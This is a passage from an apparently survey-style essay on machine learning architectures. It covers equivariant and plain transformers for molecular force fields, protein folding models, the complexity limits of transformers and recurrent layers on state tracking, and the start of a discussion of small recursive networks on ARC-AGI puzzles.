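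The model also transferred what it had learned from one set of images to another showing different kinds of objects. With 1,000 labelled examples, less than a tenth of those available, it beat the best published score. But it had about 15 million parameters, while the earlier models had at most 500,000, the customary limit. The model also learned to find the set of edges with the lowest total weight that connects a graph's nodes. It trained on graphs with 16 nodes and still scored about 85 out of 100 on graphs with 256, which is better evidence that it had learned something general.

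Stoll and colleagues aim for general-purpose graph models. Ma and colleagues hope that one nearly standard transformer could serve for language, images and graphs, so that improvements in one field would carry over to the others. Neither group argues that graph transformers are enough for general intelligence, and both still trained a separate model for each main dataset. Training a single network on text, images and graphs together, and comparing it with specialist models of the same size, would test Ma and colleagues' hope much more directly.

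## Molecules and proteins: built-in physics against learned physics

The graph benchmarks described molecules mainly by their bonds. Molecules also have a three-dimensional shape, and physicists know some exact laws that govern it. For example, a molecule's energy stays the same when the whole molecule rotates. Nobody has such exact rules for conversation or planning, so molecules are an unusually favourable case for building knowledge into a network. If plain transformers can do without that built-in knowledge even here, the argument for specialised designs elsewhere weakens.

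### Energies, forces and rotations

To simulate how a molecule moves, a program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom a tiny distance and repeats, often hundreds of thousands of times. Chemists usually get accurate forces from density functional theory (DFT), an approximate method of quantum mechanics. Its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of electrons, so a molecule twice as large takes about eight times as long. A neural network trained on DFT results can predict these forces much faster.

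The network receives the element and position of each atom and predicts the molecule's energy, E, and the force on each atom, F. Energy and force satisfy F = −∂E/∂r, where r is the atom's position, so the force points in the direction that lowers the energy fastest. Some models predict only the energy and derive the forces from this formula, which keeps the total energy in a simulation nearly constant. Others predict the forces directly, which is two to three times faster but can let the energy drift.

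If R is a rotation of the whole molecule, then

E(Rr) = E(r) and F(Rr) = R F(r)

When a molecule rotates, its energy stays the same (it is invariant) and the forces on its atoms rotate with it (they are equivariant). If a force of 2 units pulls an atom to the right, then after the molecule makes a quarter turn anticlockwise, a force of 2 units must pull the same atom upwards.

Designers can guarantee this by using only distances and angles, which don't change when the molecule rotates, or by giving the network internal vectors and allowing only operations that keep them rotating with the molecule. The alternative is data augmentation, which trains an ordinary network on randomly rotated copies of each molecule.

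*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many altered copies a network would need to learn that rotating a group of atoms, or listing them in a different order, doesn't change its energy. It assumes that atoms up to 4 ångströms away matter (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre) and that a shift of 0.1 ångströms makes a difference. A sphere of that radius has an area of about 200 square ångströms, which gives roughly 20,000 distinguishable orientations. A network can feasibly learn from that many, especially since large datasets contain similar groups of atoms in many orientations. But 30 neighbours can be listed in about 10³² orders, which is too many to cover with copies. A transformer without position codes already has the ordering symmetry, so it needs to learn only the rotational one.

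### A transformer without a graph

Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, tested how much of the physics a network could learn. They took the design of Meta's Llama 2 language model and removed its positional encodings. They gave it each atom's element and coordinates and the molecule's charge and spin, but no graph, distances or angles. They trained it on 4 million molecules from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), a collection of more than 100 million DFT results.

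Kreiman and colleagues first trained the model to predict coordinates, energies and forces as tokens, much as a language model predicts words. They then trained it to output energies and forces as ordinary numbers. In both stages they randomly rotated the molecules, which supplied knowledge of rotation through the data rather than the architecture.

The model learned the symmetry well. After a molecule was rotated, the cosine of the angle between the predicted force and the correctly rotated one averaged more than 0.99, which corresponds to an error of at most about 8 degrees. A harder test restored the position codes, which imposed an arbitrary order on the atoms. Shuffling the atoms then changed the predicted energy by less than 5% of the model's ordinary error. The count of 10³² orders is therefore too pessimistic a guide to what a network can learn approximately.

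Its attention also came to depend on the distance between atoms. In early layers, attention fell roughly with the inverse square of the distance, as electrostatic forces do. In later layers, it fell roughly in inverse proportion to the distance, as electrostatic energies do. Attention in the early layers dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, where designers of graph networks usually cut off the links between atoms. In later layers, it reached further for atoms isolated from the rest of the molecule.

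The resemblance to electrostatics is suggestive but loose, because an attention score sets how much one atom's vector contributes to another's, not how strongly the atoms attract or repel. Later layers can also amplify or cancel that contribution. In a more convincing experiment, Kreiman and colleagues gave each pair of atoms an artificial energy that fell with the first, second or fourth power of distance. The exponent they measured in the attention closely tracked the true one. It was somewhat too low but became more accurate with more data and larger models.

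The model's error also fell predictably with size. A scaling law fitted to models of 5, 30 and 90 million parameters correctly predicted the error of one with 306 million. In the token-prediction stage, the improvement continued up to 1 billion parameters without levelling off.

Kreiman and colleagues compared their largest model with a small version of eSEN, a leading equivariant graph network. Both models were trained on the same 4 million molecules with about the same compute. The test molecules had compositions that were not in the training data.

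| | eSEN, small | Plain transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6 million | 1 billion |
| Training compute (operations) | around 10²⁰ | 8.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| Energy error (meV) | 129.77 | 117.99 |
| Force error (meV/Å) | 13.01 | 18.35 |
| Time per prediction, 100 atoms | 26.3 ms | 17.2 ms |

The transformer's energy error is 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error is 41% higher, and forces determine how atoms move in a simulation. The paper's statement that the two models match is therefore too generous. The transformer is faster despite having over 150 times as many parameters, because eSEN reuses its parameters many times for each molecule and today's chips handle eSEN's operations less efficiently.

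In simulations of ten molecules, the transformer did better than its force error would suggest. Kreiman and colleagues found that its error in how often each distance between atoms occurred was 0.040, compared with 0.065 and 0.077 for two versions of small eSEN. However, the reference was a larger neural network, not DFT, and each simulation covered only 100 trillionths of a second. The energy also drifted significantly when the transformer predicted forces directly. Deriving the forces from the energy fixed this in tests on five molecules, but made training less stable.

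### More symmetry, better exponents

In the same month, *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained four kinds of graph network on up to 34 million neutral molecules from OMol25 and fitted a scaling law to each. The last column of the table follows from the fitted exponents.

| Network | Geometry built into the layers | Scaling exponent | Compute needed to halve the error |
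|---|---|---|---|
| Basic message passing | No rotational symmetry | 0.142 | 130× |
| EGNN | Arrows that rotate with the molecule | 0.173 | 55× |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among four atoms | 0.255 | 15× |
| eSEN | Arrows and more detailed directional patterns | 0.403 | 5.6× |

When eSEN's compute grows 10-fold, the basic network's must grow nearly 700-fold to keep up. By comparison, the LSTM in Gundlach and colleagues' experiment needed 24-fold growth to keep up with a transformer.

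Symmetry alone can't explain the ranking. GemNet-OC has no vector features that rotate with the molecule, yet it scales better than EGNN, probably because each of its messages combines information from four atoms. A cleaner comparison is between versions of eSEN, whose scaling exponent rose when Ngo and Ravanbakhsh let it represent finer directional patterns.

The researchers also tried to teach symmetry to the basic network during training. Adding rotated copies of the data prevented overfitting when they reused a small dataset many times, but the exponent stayed at about 0.14. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry also left the exponent unchanged, and it multiplied the training compute by six.

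Older evidence also suggests that building in symmetry reduces the training data a model needs. *Position* (2026), a paper on machine learning in quantum chemistry, cites NequIP, a 2022 network that matched or beat the force accuracy of earlier models on water and ice. NequIP used 133 training examples, while the earlier models used up to 133,500. But the earlier models already gave the same energy for a rotated molecule, so the gain came from carrying directional information through the layers. These equivariant layers often add parameters, and *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (Creed, Rein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gain in efficiency often disappears when researchers control for the extra parameters.

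### Why the two results can both be true

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers, the kind of model Kreiman and colleagues trained, because training became unstable when they enlarged them. The exponent of 0.142 therefore comes from a message-passing network, which got worse when they added layers. A transformer does not have the same restriction on range, and its exponent may differ.

They also enlarged each network only until it filled the memory of a single 40-gigabyte chip. Kreiman and colleagues ran into instability too, but they kept training by using large batches, limiting the size of each update and restarting at half the learning rate when a run failed. The instability that kept transformers out of the other study may therefore have come from the training method rather than the architecture.

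Kreiman and colleagues compared the transformer with eSEN at only one compute budget, so their results can't show whether the performance gap between the two models grows or shrinks with more compute. The transformer's smooth improvement with scale doesn't settle this, because eSEN improves with scale too.

Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, show that a transformer's accuracy can depend heavily on how it is trained. They trained a transformer together with a small second network that learned how the transformer's internal vectors should change when the molecule rotates, and penalised any mismatch. In short runs with 302 million parameters, this gave a force error of 58 meV/Å, compared with 485 meV/Å when they only added rotated copies of the molecules to the training data. With rotated copies alone, their larger transformers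 did worse than their smaller ones, the reverse of what Kreiman and colleagues found.

Elhag and colleagues' transformer reached a force error of 14.7 meV/Å after longer training and with distances between atoms added to its input. This is close to small eSEN's 13.0 but more than twice the 6.8 of a larger eSEN trained on the same 4 million molecules.

### Two direct comparisons with transformers

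*Scaling Laws for Neural Material Models* (Trikha, Chu and colleagues, 2025) compares plain transformers with EquiformerV2, an equivariant graph transformer, at predicting the energies, forces and stresses of inorganic materials. As the amount of data grew, EquiformerV2's error fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.242, against 0.052 for the transformer. The transformer's final error was about eight times higher.

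This is weak evidence about transformers at scale. Many of the transformers learned nothing and predicted a force of zero for every atom. They began to learn only at around 10¹⁵ operations, and Kreiman and colleagues used 85,000 times as many. Trikha and colleagues also added position codes based on the arbitrary order of the atoms, which broke a symmetry the transformer would otherwise have had. They acknowledge that they had too little data to fit a reliable compute law for the transformer.

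*Does equivariance matter at scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) reports a better-matched experiment, though on colliding solid objects rather than molecules. It compares a standard transformer with an equivariant transformer of the same general layout. Given the surfaces of 3 to 10 objects at two moments, each model predicted where the objects would be next. Both models had attention heads restricted to single objects, and the researchers forced both to keep each object rigid.

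The scaling exponents were 0.268 for the standard transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant one, and their uncertainty intervals overlapped. The equivariant model's error was about half the standard transformer's at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ operations. Halving the error by scaling the standard transformer would take about 13 times the compute. Building in symmetry therefore lowered the scaling law's coefficient a but did not detectably raise its exponent g.

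Even that advantage may be smaller in practice, because Brehmer and colleagues counted theoretical operations. Two models with the same count could differ as much as tenfold in training time, partly because the equivariant software was less efficient. The equivariant model also needed far less data, but the standard transformer closed this gap when trained for thousands of passes on rotated copies of the data.

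Because the two networks were so alike, this experiment isolates the effect of symmetry better than the others from 2024 and 2025. It supports a constant advantage rather than a growing one. But colliding blocks are much simpler than electrons, and fine directional detail may matter more for molecules.

### Larger tests in 2026

*A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether built-in geometry becomes less useful with scale. It shares two authors with Kreiman and colleagues' study. Its model, AllScAIP, alternates attention among neighbouring atoms with attention among all atoms, and has no built-in rotational symmetry. The researchers trained it with and without extra features that describe angles and distances. The table shows the force errors in meV/Å.

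| Parameters | Training molecules | With features | Without features | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | 9.35 | 10.21 | 9% |
| 85 million | 4 million | 6.88 | 7.55 | 10% |
| 35 million | 102 million | 6.61 | 7.22 | 9% |
| 85 million | 102 million | 5.10 | 5.23 | 3% |

Increasing only the data or only the model size barely changed how much the features helped with forces. The benefit shrank only when both increased, so the claim that it fades with scale depends heavily on the last row. In that row, the model without the features had a slightly lower energy error and ran 3.6 times faster. Attention among all atoms was still valuable in the largest of these models, where removing it raised the force error by a further 18%.

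AllScAIP learned rotation almost perfectly, with an average cosine of 0.9999. Unlike a plain transformer, though, it keeps a list of each atom's neighbours and their distances, and one version derives forces from the energy. It beat equivariant networks on only some tests. AllScAIP had the best average rank in OMol25's test suite and was far more accurate for stretched molecules, where distant atoms matter. On ordinary force prediction, the larger eSEN was ahead by 1% with 4 million training molecules and by 7% with 102 million. More data evidently did not close the gap, though the runs may have differed in compute.

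Bigi and colleagues came closer to parity using a network called PET, which runs a standard transformer on the links around each atom. Their 730-million-parameter version scored 0.924 on Matbench Discovery, a test of finding stable materials, while eSEN scored 0.925. On the SPICE set of molecules, a smaller version of PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven categories and lower force errors in five. PET needed three times as many passes through the data, but each pass took less compute, so the total was probably similar.

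Small violations of symmetry can still cause problems. In one crystal form of titanium, the atoms are arranged so symmetrically that the forces on them cancel, although the form is unstable at low temperature. An equivariant network keeps the crystal in that form because it predicts forces of exactly zero. PET's tiny errors pushed the crystal into a different structure. This may help someone looking for a stable form, but it would give misleading results in an automated study of the original form. Averaging the predictions over many rotations reduced the problem without removing it.

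Developers are nevertheless moving away from strict symmetry. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026) describes this as a growing pattern in molecular modelling, partly because exactly equivariant networks can be hard to train at scale. In June 2026, Creed and colleagues, including leading researchers from the groups behind PET and AllScAIP, still called it an open question whether built-in physics keeps its advantage at extreme scale.

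The 2026 results are strong evidence that a network does not need built-in rotational symmetry to compete. They do not refute Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's exponents, because neither study fitted compute scaling laws to a plain transformer and an equivariant network on the same molecules. A decisive test would be to train both on all of OMol25 at several compute budgets, tune each separately, and compare their scaling slopes in both operations and hours.

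### What AlphaFold dropped

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into shapes. AlphaFold 2, which Google DeepMind released in 2021, predicts the shape from the sequence, using a highly specialised architecture. It compares the sequence with those of related proteins and keeps a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. "Triangle" updates treat each pair as one side of a triangle with a third amino acid, and adjust its entry using the entries for the other two sides, because the three distances have to be consistent. An equivariant module then places the amino acids in space.

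AlphaFold 3 (2024) replaced the equivariant module with a diffusion model, which starts with random atom positions and removes the noise step by step. It learns about rotation from randomly rotated training examples. According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found no benefit from equivariance. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) calls AlphaFold 3 the most notable case of a wider move towards data augmentation, which has given similar performance with simpler software and less compute. The paper also notes that these projects involve only a few kinds of symmetry, including ones that transformers learn easily, so the approach may not work as well for other symmetries.

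However, AlphaFold 3 is far from a plain transformer. It kept the table of pairs and the triangle updates. It also changed so much besides equivariance that its success doesn't show how much equivariance alone matters.

Apple's SimpleFold (2025) removed much more. It consists mainly of general-purpose transformer layers, with no table of pairs, triangle updates or comparison with related sequences. Its 3-billion-parameter version, the largest, reached over 95% of AlphaFold 2's performance on most measures on CAMEO22, a standard set of test proteins. SimpleFold relies on a separate language model trained on protein sequences, which can supply some of the information that AlphaFold 2 gets from related proteins.

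SimpleFold learned from about 9 million structures predicted by earlier models, many of them by AlphaFold 2, and a much smaller number from laboratory experiments. Much of its training data therefore depended on a specialised design that had already turned scarce experimental data into plentiful examples. SimpleFold is good evidence that a nearly plain transformer can represent protein folding and learn it from enough examples, but much weaker evidence that such a transformer could have learned folding from the experimental structures alone.

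## Tracking a changing state: what a fixed number of layers cannot compute

A network can't learn a calculation that no setting of its parameters performs, however much training data it gets. The best-known candidate for such a calculation is a version of the shell game. Five cups are in a row, with a ball under the first, and someone swaps two cups at a time, many times. A model reads the list of swaps and has to output the ball's final position.

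The same problem takes many forms. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) gives as examples five people trading coins, a program that swaps the values of its variables, and a chess game in which each move is written only as a starting square and a target square. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves that following the cups in a video of a shell game is equally hard.

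### Layers as steps

Suppose the first four swaps are 1–2, 3–5, 2–4 and 1–2, where the numbers stand for places in the row. The first swap moves the ball from place 1 to place 2, and the third moves it to place 4. The other two don't move it. If the first swap had been 1–3 instead, the ball would have moved to place 3 and then to place 5, and the last two swaps would not have moved it. Whether a swap moves the ball depends on the earlier swaps, so a model can't pick out the relevant ones in advance.

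A person follows the swaps one at a time, so 10,000 swaps take 10,000 steps. Each layer of a transformer processes all the input tokens at once, and the layers run one after another. A transformer with 80 layers therefore has 80 sequential steps, whether the list contains ten swaps or a million.

It can use those steps more efficiently than a person does by merging swaps in pairs. For example, swapping 1–2 and then 3–5 sends places 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to places 2, 1, 5, 4 and 3. A second round merges these results in pairs, and so on. Three rounds cover 8 swaps, and 14 rounds cover more than 10,000. But every doubling of the list needs another round, so a fixed number of rounds is too few for a long enough list.

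### TC⁰ and NC¹

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. This gives strong reason to doubt that a better method than merging in pairs could track a changing state with a fixed number of layers.

The class is defined by circuits, which are networks of simple gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a certain number of its inputs are 1. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve with a fixed depth, meaning that the longest path through the circuit doesn't grow with the input. The number of gates may grow, but only polynomially with the input's length. The proof shows that such circuits can compute everything a transformer layer computes, so a fixed number of layers needs only a fixed depth. It assumes that the number of bits in each of the transformer's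 internal numbers grows at most logarithmically with the input's length.

In a second class, NC¹, circuit depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes only two inputs. David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the problem of the five cups is complete for NC¹, so a simple translation turns any problem in NC¹ into a question about rearranging five items. If fixed-depth threshold circuits could follow the cups, they could solve every problem in NC¹, and the two classes would be the same.

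Most complexity theorists believe that the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it. Merrill and colleagues point out that no problem solvable in polynomial time has been shown to lie outside TC⁰. The conclusion that transformers can't follow the cups therefore holds only if the classes differ.

Five is the smallest number of cups for which this argument works. The order of presses on a single light switch doesn't matter. The light has changed if the number of presses is odd, and a threshold circuit can count all the presses at once. Rearrangements of up to four items break down into a few rounds of such counting, but those of five items do not.

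Merrill and Sabharwal limit their theorem to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may do perfectly well on short ones. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads back its own output, as language models normally do.

However, TC⁰ is only an upper bound, and real transformers may be able to compute much less. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) summarises results for transformers that store each number in a fixed number of bits. Under one model of computer arithmetic, the only values such a transformer can track in texts of any length are those that never change once the text has set them.

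### Writing down the state

A chain of thought removes the difficulty by letting the model use its written text as a memory that changes step by step. After each swap, the model writes the ball's new place, producing 2, 2, 4, 4. To write the next place, it needs only the previous place and the next swap, which attention can look up in a few layers.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this adds. The table gives their results, with a tighter limit for the second row from their later work.

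| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | Still nothing outside TC⁰ |
| In proportion to n | Any task for a machine with a fixed number of states, including the cups |
| A polynomial of n | Exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The last row covers most of what people regard as practical computation. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any computer program by storing the program's memory in the text it writes. These proofs use slightly idealised transformers. In the 2023 paper, for instance, attention divides all its weight evenly among the tokens with the highest score.

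Following 64,000 swaps in this way is slow, because it takes 64,000 notes, and error-prone, because later swaps never correct an earlier mistake. Once the model has recorded a ball under the wrong cup, its notes keep placing that ball under a wrong cup until it makes another mistake. If each note were right 99.99% of the time, the model would finish the list without an error only about 0.2% of the time. At 99.999%, it would succeed about half the time.

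### Adding layers, or using them again

More layers also help, and surprisingly few are necessary. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that a transformer can follow n swaps with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for 64 swaps, 64 layers for 16,384, and 80 layers for about 260,000. A limit that applies only to "long enough" inputs may therefore lie beyond anything a large model meets in practice, provided that training finds such an efficient method and the model has layers to spare for it.

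Transformers do learn something similar when trained only on this task. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 rearrangements of five items. They recorded how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in the formula. On their fitted line, 6 layers reach about 23 rearrangements and 24 layers reach about 310. If the line continued, 61 layers would reach 64,000, although that is far beyond the lengths they tested.

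Making the layers wider hardly helped. With 6 layers, each doubling of the vectors' length let the model track only about seven more rearrangements, so an eightfold increase raised the number from roughly 9 to 30. This fits the theory, under which width would have to grow faster than any polynomial to make up for missing depth.

A network can gain the extra depth by repeating layers instead of adding new ones. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a single network can follow a list of any length n if it repeats a block of 8 layers log₂ n times (rounded up) and then applies 9 final layers. For 64,000 swaps, that means 16 loops, or 137 layers of computation, with the parameters of only 17 layers. In theory, this takes far fewer sequential steps than writing 64,000 notes.

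However, the number of loops has to grow with the input. With a fixed number, everything the model can compute in one pass is still in TC⁰. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) similarly argues that looping does not let a model track a state indefinitely, because information still moves only as far as the depth permits. If another widely held conjecture is true, there are problems that a model cannot solve even with logarithmic depth, such as computing the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. A model can solve that problem if it writes out a polynomial number of steps.

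A model can also combine depth with notes. If it can handle 64 swaps in one pass, it needs to write down the ball's position only after every 64th swap, so 1,000 notes would cover 64,000 swaps.

### Recurrence is not enough by itself

A recurrent network such as an LSTM can follow the cups because it applies a non-linear update at every token, but that update also makes it slow to train. Many newer recurrent layers use a linear update so that training can run in parallel. Merrill and colleagues proved that two prominent ones, S4 and Mamba, can't solve problems outside TC⁰ either.

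These designs belong to a family called state-space models. Their state h changes at each token x by the rule

hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + Bₜxₜ

where A and B are matrices. In S4, A is the same for every token. In Mamba it depends on the token but is diagonal, so it only multiplies each entry of the state by a number. Multiplying by several numbers gives the same result in any order, whereas the order of swaps matters. Swapping 1–2 and then 2–3 takes the ball from place 1 to place 3, but the reverse order takes it to place 2.

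Merrill and colleagues confirmed the difference by training models on sequences of rearrangements of five items and counting the layers each model needed to exceed 90% accuracy. An ordinary recurrent network needed only one layer at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences grew, and transformers needed at least as many as the other two. A version of S4 whose matrix depended on the token and could mix the entries of the state also needed only one layer.

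That matrix is expensive to use in a large model. DeltaNet is a cheaper recurrent design whose state-changing matrix is

I − βkkᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, k is a vector of length 1 and β is a number. The network computes k and β from the token. Suppose there are two places, the state (1, 0) means that the ball is in the first, and k = (1, −1)/√2. With β = 1, the matrix averages the two entries and gives (0.5, 0.5), which no longer shows where the ball is. With β = 2, it swaps them and gives (0, 1), which means that the ball is now in the second place.

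The original DeltaNet limits β to values between 0 and 1. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) doubles the range to between 0 and 2. The eigenvalue 1 − β, the factor by which the matrix multiplies the vector k, can then be negative. The change needs no extra compute, and models with up to 1.3 billion parameters still trained stably.

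A single token may also describe a rearrangement that takes several swaps, up to four for five items. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) therefore lets the layer apply several such matrices per token, with computation that grows in proportion to their number. The table compares results with five items.

| Design | Layers | Input | Longest training sequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
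| DeltaNet, β up to 1 | 5 | Single swaps | 32 | Works only slightly beyond 32 |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 1 | Single swaps | 32 | Learns the task fully |
| DeltaNet, β up to 2 | 5 | Any rearrangement | 32 | No sequence fully correct by length 30 |
| DeltaProduct, 4 matrices per token | 1 | Any rearrangement | 128 | Reliable beyond 128, in tests up to 512 |

*RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that its recurrent design can track five items with one layer and imitate any machine with a fixed number of states using a small, constant number of layers.

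All of these layers still train in parallel, because a computer can merge their matrices in pairs, just as it can merge swaps. The number of rounds of merging grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, and this growth takes the layers beyond TC⁰. In 2022 Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any design as parallel as the transformer would have similar limits. The newer layers are a little less parallel than the transformer, which lets them compute a good deal more.

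Developers have been slow to use this. Peng and colleagues allowed only part of the negative range in their released language models because training became unstable. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Olmo Hybrid* that the recent models Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5, which use relatives of DeltaNet, leave out the negative values altogether.

The same paper also shows why recurrent layers shouldn't replace attention completely. Suppose each cup hides a number that points to an entry in a long list, and the model must give the entry for the cup that ends up first. A recurrent layer can follow the cups, but its fixed-size state can't hold a long enough list. Attention can look up the entry but can't follow the cups. A model with both kinds of layer can do the task, and in small experiments it stayed accurate at lengths where models with only one kind failed.

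### What training finds

The theorems concern what a model could do with some setting of its parameters, but training often fails to find such a setting. Grazzi and colleagues tested whether models could tell if a string contains an odd number of ones, which is the light switch problem again and lies within TC⁰. They trained the models on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 40 to 256. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a transformer scored 0.02, as did DeltaNet with its original range. DeltaNet with the doubled range scored 1.00.

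Siems and colleagues proved that two DeltaNet layers are enough to track rearrangements of three items, yet the two-layer models they trained did poorly. For four items, the general theory calls for three matrices per token, but DeltaProduct needed only two. This works because rearrangements of four items correspond to rotations of a cube, and two reflections make a rotation. When the researchers examined the trained network, they found that it had learned to use this shortcut.

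Multiplication is another task where an early failure is weak evidence about the theorem. In 2023 Dziri and colleagues tested GPT-4 on tasks such as multiplying long numbers. According to Merrill and Sabharwal's summary, GPT-4 did worse as the chain of dependent calculations grew longer. Many readers took this as evidence of a basic limit on transformers, but multiplication lies within TC⁰, so the theorem doesn't rule it out even in a single pass, and GPT-4 could in any case write out its working. The result is now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-6 Astra can apparently do far longer calculations without writing anything down.

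*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* provides the best current evidence. It introduces StateBench, a benchmark whose problems have four levels of difficulty and up to 64,000 changes to a set of variables. Small models of 275 million parameters were first trained on sequences of 8 to 256 changes. Four commercial models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash) were then given the same kinds of problem.

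| Level | Small transformers | Small Gated DeltaNet, with negative values | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set a value once | Fail on longer sequences | Perfect up to 64,000 changes | Strong |
| Overwrite a value | Fail on longer sequences | Perfect up to 64,000 changes | Strong |
| Add to a value | Fail on longer sequences | Perfect up to 64,000 changes | Chance level on long inputs |
| Swap two values | Don't fully learn even the training lengths | Work up to about 10 times the training length | Chance level on long inputs |

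Long inputs here means between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. The small transformers with rotary position codes handled sequences about ten times as long as those in training, while those without position codes began to fail immediately.

The commercial models' results show a real weakness, but the theorem doesn't explain them well. Addition that wraps around to zero at a maximum is a form of counting and lies within TC⁰, yet the models failed at it as they did at swaps. They are also reasoning models, which could in principle write down every change. A more likely explanation is that small errors build up. Changing one step usually changes the final answer in the two harder levels, but rarely does in the two easier ones, where most values never affect the result or are later replaced.

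A better architecture also needs suitable training to solve the problem. The researchers tested two open models with 7 billion parameters, the transformer Olmo 3 and a hybrid version of it that includes recurrent layers with negative values. Both were at chance level on swaps at every length, although the hybrid's layers can represent the solution. Predicting ordinary text had evidently not taught the hybrid to use those layers for this task. Models also did much better on the same problems when they were written as sentences about "magic numbers" than as instructions for filling in a spreadsheet.

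Proofs about these designs can depend on details as small as rounding error. Grazzi and colleagues proved that recurrent layers without negative values can't tell odd from even at arbitrary lengths. The StateBench paper reports an exception, which works only because rounding errors make the state alternate between two values. The earlier proof had not allowed for such errors.

### With notes and code

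The theorems limit what a model can compute in one pass, but current systems rarely have to answer in one pass. A transformer that writes enough notes can in principle carry out any polynomial-time calculation, so the theorems don't prove that general intelligence needs a different architecture. Because of these limits, though, a transformer without notes or a number of loops that grows with the input would be a poor candidate for general intelligence.

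A model that can run code can easily solve the cup problem. It copies each swap into a line of Python, which it can do without knowing where the ball is, and the interpreter carries out the steps in order without mistakes. The number of layers therefore hardly matters for tasks of this kind if the model has an interpreter and uses it. A short program would solve every problem in StateBench, so the commercial models evidently did not write and run one.

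This works less well when the model needs to know the current state to understand the next change. In a novel or a long negotiation, a reader can work out where an object went from "she gave it back" only by remembering who had it before. The model therefore has to update its notes as it reads, rather than translate the whole text into code and then run it. These updates take extra tokens, and errors can build up. A suitable recurrent layer updates its state at every token anyway, so it would have the clearest advantage here.

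It is still unclear how often real tasks require such tracking. StateBench examined short Python programs from CruxEval, a test of code understanding, and measured at how many steps altering a value could change the final output. The programs formed two main groups. In one, almost every step mattered, as with the cups, and in the other hardly any did. At least some ordinary code therefore has the harder structure, but nobody has measured how common it is in other kinds of text, or how much of the performance gap between architectures it explains.

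## Small recursive networks on ARC-AGI puzzles

In 2025 two very small networks that apply the same few layers repeatedly drew wide attention by beating several leading language models on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests meant to measure progress towards general intelligence. One had 27 million parameters and the other 7 million. Because both were less than a thousandth the size of those language models, their results seemed to show that better design matters more than scale.

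### The puzzles and the argument behind them

An ARC-AGI task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each pair made up of an input and its output. In an easy task, every input might contain several grey shapes, and every output might be the same grid with the largest shape turned red. The solver has to work out the rule from these pairs and apply it to a new input, and gets two attempts.

François Chollet devised the test in 2019. Because developers can produce skill at a fixed task with enough training data, Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills instead. In simplified form, his measure is

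intelligence = (skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (built-in knowledge + experience)

averaged over many tasks. Suppose two systems have the same built-in knowledge and become equally good at a new game, one after 10 rounds and the other after 10,000. An ordinary benchmark would rank them as equal, but by this measure the first is more intelligent. Training on more text raises a model's skill, but it also raises the denominator, so scale alone need not add any intelligence. ARC-AGI tries to keep the denominator small. Its puzzles require only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, and each has its own rule.

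Early results seemed to support Chollet's view. Language models grew enormously between 2020 and early 2024, but by the end of that period the top score on the first version of the test was only 33%. Chollet and his colleagues concluded that the models were memorising more without becoming more general. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games whose rules and goals the player must discover.

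### Two networks that revise their answers

The larger network is the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), from Sapient, a laboratory in Singapore. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as two interacting transformer modules, one low-level and one high-level. Each module has four layers and its own state, a set of vectors that it updates repeatedly. In each round, the low-level module updates its state twice, then the high-level module uses the result to update its own state once, and this cycle runs twice. The network then outputs a complete grid and a score that determines whether it stops or starts another round from the current states.

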